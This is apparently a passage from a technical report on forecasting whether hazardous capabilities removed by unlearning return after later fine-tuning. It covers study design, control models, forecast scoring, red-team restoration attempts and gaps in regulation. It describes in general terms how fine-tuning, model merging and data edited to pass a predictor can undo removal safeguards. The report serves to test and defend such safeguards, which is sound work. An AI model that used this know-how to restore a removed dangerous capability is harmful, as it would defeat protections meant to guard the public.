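| Sharpness-aware unlearning | Suppressed knowledge in a flat region | Longer training on the removed material | Short and long relearning |
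| TAR | Suppressed knowledge | Data chosen to restore the capability | Six harmless tasks on one model; fine-tuning attacks |
| Distillation into a fresh model | What the teacher's outputs reveal | Text on the removed subject | Relearning on small models; a partial version on WMDP |

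## Testing a forecast before the model is released

Before relying on a forecast of regrowth, a developer needs to know how often such forecasts are wrong. To find out, someone has to write down predictions, run the training, and compare the predictions with the results. Researchers already use control models, repeated measurements, and test data kept apart from the data used to build a predictor. The rest of the study design described here is a proposal to sample datasets from real use, hide whole kinds of task from the forecaster, and score the forecasts with methods from weather forecasting. Nobody appears to have run the full study for regrowth.

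### What to fix in advance

The developer first chooses a test of the hazardous capability. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", recommends held-out tasks that depend on the removed capability but reuse none of the prompts in the forget set. For hazardous biology, the developer could reasonably use one of the stricter versions of WMDP plus some questions that need written answers. The developer should also reserve a second set of questions to confirm any return of the capability that the main test detects.

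The next step is to choose the threshold, the training recipe and the training budget. The threshold has to be far enough above the altered model's score that chance variation is unlikely to reach it. A score on WMDP's biology questions has a standard error of about one point, so with a threshold only two points above the altered model's score, some models would appear to regain the capability by chance.

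The forecaster then gives a probability for each pairing of an altered model with a dataset, and deposits the list with someone else before the first run. This guards against choosing a flattering analysis afterwards. When Song and colleagues tried to predict which individual facts would come back, the version of the test they had fixed in advance did no better than guessing. If they had tried twenty versions and reported only the best, their result would probably have looked better by luck alone.

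### Which datasets to include

Most experiments on regrowth use a few datasets that researchers chose for convenience. These experiments show that a capability can return, but not how often this would happen, because nobody knows how common such datasets are among real users. To estimate this, a fine-tuning service could draw a random sample from its customers' past jobs, with their permission. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could sample from the datasets people have used to fine-tune similar public models, giving popular datasets a greater chance of selection.

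The developer sorts the sample into families, such as maths, programming, translation and customer service, and withholds some families from the forecaster entirely. Splitting the datasets at random is not enough, because two collections of school maths problems are so alike that a forecaster who had seen the result for one could repeat it for the other. That would not show how well the method works on legal contracts. Jin and Ren made a similar split when they forecast forgetting, and their best method did only slightly better than a simple one on tasks it had not trained on.

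The sample should include text both close to and far from the removed subject, because the altered models' ranking by resistance can depend on how closely the text is related to that subject. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares versions of Zephyr-7B made with K-FADE, RMU and ELM. The K-FADE version resisted best after 200 steps of training on Wikipedia text, but it remained susceptible to training on documents related to the removed subject, so a test using only Wikipedia would have overstated its safety.

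### Running the training

The developer trains on every dataset for the same number of steps, since differences in the amount of training could otherwise look like differences between the datasets. The developer also repeats each run with several random seeds, which change the order of the examples. If a dataset restores the capability in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it, while the chance that five runs all miss it is only 17%.

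The developer also tests the model throughout training, as some researchers already do. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), for example, reports the score at five points during a stress test. Frequent testing catches a capability that returns and then fades, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the true score is one standard error below the threshold, a single test will produce a score above the threshold 16% of the time. If the developer runs ten tests with independent errors, at least one will do so 82% of the time. The real figure would be lower because tests that reuse the same questions share some of their error, but the developer should still confirm a crossing with the reserve questions before counting it.

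Finally, the developer repeats the study on a model of another size without adjusting the predictor. If the predictor works only on the model it was tuned for, the developer would have to redo the whole study for every release.

Testing sixty datasets with three seeds on three models (the altered model and two controls) takes 540 training runs, and adding a second model size doubles that.

### What the two controls rule out

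The developer gives the original model and a retain-only model the same training as the altered one. If the original's score barely moves, the altered model's gain is not just a general improvement at answering this kind of question. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* also makes this check. If the retain-only model's score barely moves, that rules out new learning from the data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* includes this second control, and *Position* treats recovery as a sign of latent knowledge only when it exceeds any gain in the retain-only model. Neither control rules out the repair of general damage, so the developer also needs to run a broad test such as MMLU on the altered model before and after training.

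A retain-only model is expensive to train, and the small retain set used in unlearning can't replace the pretraining data. When Sasaki and colleagues trained a model from random weights on their retain set alone, it never acquired basic language ability and scored nearly 0%. For a large model, the practical choices are a pair of smaller models, one pretrained with the hazardous text and one without, or a trial on a harmless subject that the developer can add and remove cheaply.

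The controls explain why a score rose, but they shouldn't determine whether the result counts as dangerous. A model that exceeds the threshold because harmless data let it rebuild the subject can do as much harm as one that recovered old knowledge. The forecast should therefore predict the altered model's actual score. The controls then show whether a better removal method would have helped.

### Catching real cases without too many false alarms

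Suppose 5% of 200 datasets would bring the capability back. A predictor catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless ones:

real cases = 0.05 × 200 = 10, of which it catches 0.8 × 10 = 8

false alarms = 0.1 × 190 = 19

The predictor flags 27 of the 200 datasets. Of these, 8 cause regrowth, and the predictor misses 2 others that do. About seven in ten warnings are wrong, even though the predictor is fairly good, because harmless datasets are so much more common. The warnings are still useful because a flagged dataset has a 30% chance of causing regrowth, compared with about 1% for the rest. The developer could test 27 models closely instead of 200.

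Overall accuracy would be a poor way to judge this predictor. It is correct on 179 of the 200 datasets, or 89.5%, but always predicting that nothing would return would be correct on 95% and catch no real cases. The developer should report the share of real cases caught and the number of false alarms.

The share of real cases that the predictor catches is hard to measure. If a study finds ten real cases and the predictor catches eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. To narrow it to about ten points either side, the developer would need roughly 60 real cases, which means testing 1,200 datasets if 5% of them bring the capability back. The developer could use fewer runs by deliberately including more of the datasets that look risky and correcting for this afterwards. A dataset with five times the usual chance of selection would count for a fifth as much in the totals.

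### Scoring probabilities

Rank correlation measures whether the forecaster put the datasets in the right order. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n (n² − 1) )

where n is the number of datasets and d the difference between a dataset's forecast rank and its actual one. If a forecaster ranks five datasets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the measured ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A developer choosing the safest of a dozen datasets may need nothing more. But the correlation would be the same whether all five datasets passed the threshold or none did.

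If a decision depends on whether a forecast crosses a threshold, the probabilities themselves have to be accurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the datasets it gives a 30% chance of causing regrowth do cause it. Small studies can check this only roughly. If 27 datasets each have a 30% chance, we would expect about 8 to cause regrowth, but anything from 4 to 12 would be unsurprising.

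The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the forecast probability that training on dataset i brings the capability back, and y_i is 1 if the capability returned and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

A forecast should beat two simple baselines on this score. One always predicts that the capability will return. The other gives every dataset the same probability, the average rate at which the capability returns, which the developer must estimate from earlier runs and not from the results being scored. The table compares both baselines with the predictor from the example, used in two ways.

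| Forecast for the 200 datasets | Brier score | Real cases flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always returns | 0.950 | 10 of 10 | 190 |
| It returns at the average rate (5% for every dataset) | 0.048 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Predictor, with 100% for flagged datasets and 0% for the rest | 0.105 | 8 of 10 | 19 |
| Predictor, with 30% for flagged datasets and 1% for the rest | 0.038 | 8 of 10 | 19 |

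The last two rows contain the same flags. They score worse than a forecast of the average rate when treated as certainties, but improve on that forecast's score by a fifth when treated as calibrated probabilities.

The removal method determines which rival forecast is harder to beat. "It always returns" does terribly when only 5% of datasets cause regrowth. It would be hard to beat for ordinary unlearning of biology, since most of Jin and colleagues' large removals failed almost completely. If a capability returned in 90% of cases, always predicting a return would score 0.10 and predicting the average rate would score 0.09, which leaves little room for improvement. The developer should therefore report results for each removal method separately. Pooling fragile and durable removals would let a forecaster do well just by recognising the method.

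### What sixty clean results show

Now suppose the developer trains an altered model on 60 independently sampled datasets and the capability never returns. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is r, the chance of seeing no returns is (1 − r)^60, and the 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^60 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of datasets gives nearly the same answer. To bring that upper bound below 1%, the developer would need to test 299 datasets, none of which brought the capability back.

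If a model's weights are public, a 5% upper bound on the chance that a user's training brings the capability back is not very reassuring. If the true chance were 5% and a hundred users trained the model independently, the capability would almost certainly return for at least one of them.

The calculation also assumes that the datasets are independent. If the 60 came from six families of ten, and each family's members behaved alike, the study would effectively contain six results, and the upper bound would be 39%. A developer who ran 60 seeds on one dataset would learn a lot, but only about that dataset. The bound applies only to the population sampled, so 60 English instruction datasets provide no bound for training on Hindi text or genome sequences.

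### A precedent for held-out checking

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the side effects of a change such as unlearning while guarding against false discoveries. The model answers the same prompts, grouped by topic, before and after the change. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, for example that the changed model gives vaguer answers.

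A second language model then tests the proposal on prompts that were not shown to the first. It reads a single answer, without being told which version wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version or the other. The difference counts as validated if the scores separate the two versions better than chance. All answers to a given prompt are kept together, either in the set used to propose differences or in the set used to test them, so that near-copies don't appear in both.

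At the usual 5% significance level, about seven of 135 proposals would pass by chance even if the two versions behaved identically. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of false findings among those reported to 5%. A developer comparing forty possible predictors of regrowth needs a similar correction, because two would probably seem to work by luck.

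Pope and colleagues tested the method on differences they had planted themselves. They prompted one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and ran the method four times for each persona. It identified the persona in every run, even though they searched only among topics that were not about that persona.

Pope and colleagues then tried the method on real changes. It validated 108 of 135 proposed differences in a model trained on another model's reasoning, and none of 135 in a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned Harry Potter. They take the zero as evidence that the method doesn't report differences that aren't there. That is reasonable, but nobody knew that there were no differences to find. Comparing two identical copies of a model would be a cleaner check.

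The planted differences were also much easier to detect than the real ones. Given one answer from each version, the second model could tell which was which 94% of the time for the personas, but only 59% of the time for the validated differences in the unlearned model. The validated differences came from a different collection of prompts, which asked the models to complete sentences about people and other subjects. On these prompts, the method validated about 10 of 50 proposed differences, which showed that the unlearned model more often left blanks, made factual errors or gave vague answers. Whether the method found a side effect depended on which prompts the researchers used.

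A developer could borrow the idea of planted cases for a regrowth study. The developer would include a few datasets known to restore knowledge of a harmless subject and a few known not to, then check that the study classified them correctly. Some of the planted cases should be faint, so that the check gives some evidence of how well the study handles hard cases. However, Pope and colleagues audit a finished model, so their method can confirm an unexpected change after training but can't forecast one.

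### Forecasting or testing the trained model

Instead of forecasting, a developer can run the training and test the resulting model. This measures the capability directly, and the result reflects all the effects of the training, including ones nobody anticipated. The test can still miss a capability it doesn't cover, but so can a forecast of the same test score.

When the developer does the later training itself, it can test directly whether the capability has come back, and the only extra work is running the test. A forecast can still help it choose among datasets before an expensive run or decide how often to test during the run, but it shouldn't replace the test at the end.

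A fine-tuning service can run an automatic multiple-choice test on every finished model and reserve expert testing for models that fail it or that the forecast flagged. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar division for the company's own models, with quick evaluations that keep up with frequent releases and periodic deeper investigations to validate those evaluations.

The service should also test some unflagged models at random, because if it tested only the flagged ones, it would never discover what the forecast missed. In the example with 200 datasets, closely testing 20 of the 173 unflagged ones would give only a 22% chance of finding at least one of the two missed cases, so the service would have to pool the results over many months.

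The service can also repeat the removal after each training job. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests adding the K-FADE change to the weights a second time, which takes little compute because the developer has already calculated it. If this works reliably, repeating the removal and testing the result may be better than forecasting whether the first removal will last. The test is still necessary because the customer's training has moved the weights since the developer calculated the change.

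Forecasting is most useful when a model's weights are public, because the developer can't run most of the training that users will do. The developer can still run a random sample of that training, which gives a more trustworthy estimate of how often the capability returns than a predictor does. The predictor is useful for identifying which untested datasets are risky, so that the developer can warn users to test for the capability after training on similar data.

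When a capability could help someone cause mass casualties and the developer can't control who trains the model, a worst-case test should replace both. Trusted specialists working in a secure setting try to restore the capability with the skills and resources of a realistic attacker. If they succeed easily, the developer shouldn't count the removal as a safeguard for public weights, even if harmless data rarely brings the capability back. If they fail, an accidental return is less likely too, though no team can try everything. Ordinary unlearning would probably fail this test, since none of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* withstood fine-tuning attacks.

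The same reasoning applies to a fine-tuning service that doesn't know its customers, because a forecast based on past jobs doesn't cover an attacker's data.

### What can invalidate the results

A predictor that passed every test can become unreliable when people start training on new kinds of data. A service that validated its predictor on chat instructions in January might receive mostly records of software agents at work by June. The developer can compare new training jobs with the validation sample and directly test the unfamiliar ones.

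The forecast may also be wrong for a customer who starts from a version that someone else has already trained, because it is based on training that starts from the altered model's weights. Two rounds of training that are each safe alone could restore the capability when combined.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) introduces GSU, a method meant to stop a model from acquiring a forbidden capability, and tests it over two successive rounds of training. The researchers trained a protected version of Qwen3.5-2B on economics and then deliberately tried to teach it the forbidden material. It scored 5.1% on their measure of the attack's success, compared with 6.5% for an unprotected model after the same two rounds. The economics training had not cancelled the protection, but the advantage was only 1.4 points, and the researchers limit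 their conclusion to this harmless task and this amount of attack training. A validation study should also train models on some pairs of datasets in succession, using both orders.

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than ordinary fine-tuning because the model writes its own training text during the run. A forecaster can read the tasks and reward rules beforehand, but not that text, which changes as the model changes. A short trial run would supply a sample of it. Until someone validates a predictor on reinforcement learning runs, forecasters shouldn't assume that results from ordinary fine-tuning apply to them.

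People also merge models by averaging their weights. If one of the models never had the capability removed, merging may partly restore it without any further training. A forecast based on training data doesn't cover this case because there is no new training data, so the merged model needs to be tested directly.

A weak hazard test undermines the study even if the statistics are careful. If models can pass it by choosing the longest answer, the forecaster may learn to predict which datasets teach that trick. Barez and colleagues warn that focusing on a few measures can lead people to neglect other ways unlearning fails in practice. Researchers should therefore give some models a very different test, such as a long practical task on a harmless stand-in for the removed subject.

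A predictor can also stop working once developers train models against it, as happened with J-Access, or if customers learn the score and edit their data until it passes. The developer should therefore keep one predictor out of development and validate it again on models built after its introduction.

### Do any rules require a new test?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest. Its rules for the most capable models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a developer to update its risk report when the reasons for considering a model acceptable no longer hold, for example because further post-training, including fine-tuning, has materially changed the model's capabilities. If the developer made the change deliberately and plans to release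 the changed model, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing it.

Fine-tuning triggers this duty only if the change is material, and when a capability regrows by accident, the developer may not know that anything has changed until it runs a test. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies. A developer that relies on a capability staying removed could reasonably make every round of fine-tuning a trigger point, but the Code doesn't require it to.

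Two other provisions require developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would fail and to consider how likely their safeguards are to become less effective. A validated forecast of regrowth would be direct evidence on both. Under the Code, safeguards should also withstand deliberate fine-tuning attacks, to a degree that depends on how the developer releases the model, so a forecast that covers only harmless data would not be enough. The people who led the drafting assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

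Companies' own policies are looser on this point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, and to a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. The reporting rules don't list fine-tuning as a trigger. A model that regained a removed capability might not count as "significantly more capable" either, because it would only be back at the level of the original model, which the company may already have assessed.

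Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company's 2025 framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). The rule may change again, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft describes its guidelines as voluntary, so it can recommend a new test but can't require one.

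Companies that fine-tune someone else's model face even fewer demands. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). By that wording, the return of a hazardous capability could qualify, but the Commission judges significance mainly by computing power. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the threshold as more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, and acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below it. Even above the threshold, the company's duties cover only its modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that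 the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer.

Regrowth takes far less computing than that. The 250 million tokens that undid most of Jin and colleagues' large biology removals would be about 0.05% of the original training for a model like those of O'Brien and colleagues. A customer would have to train such a model on more than 700 times as many tokens to reach the threshold. A company that restored a hazardous capability by accident would therefore normally have no duty under these guidelines to test for it.
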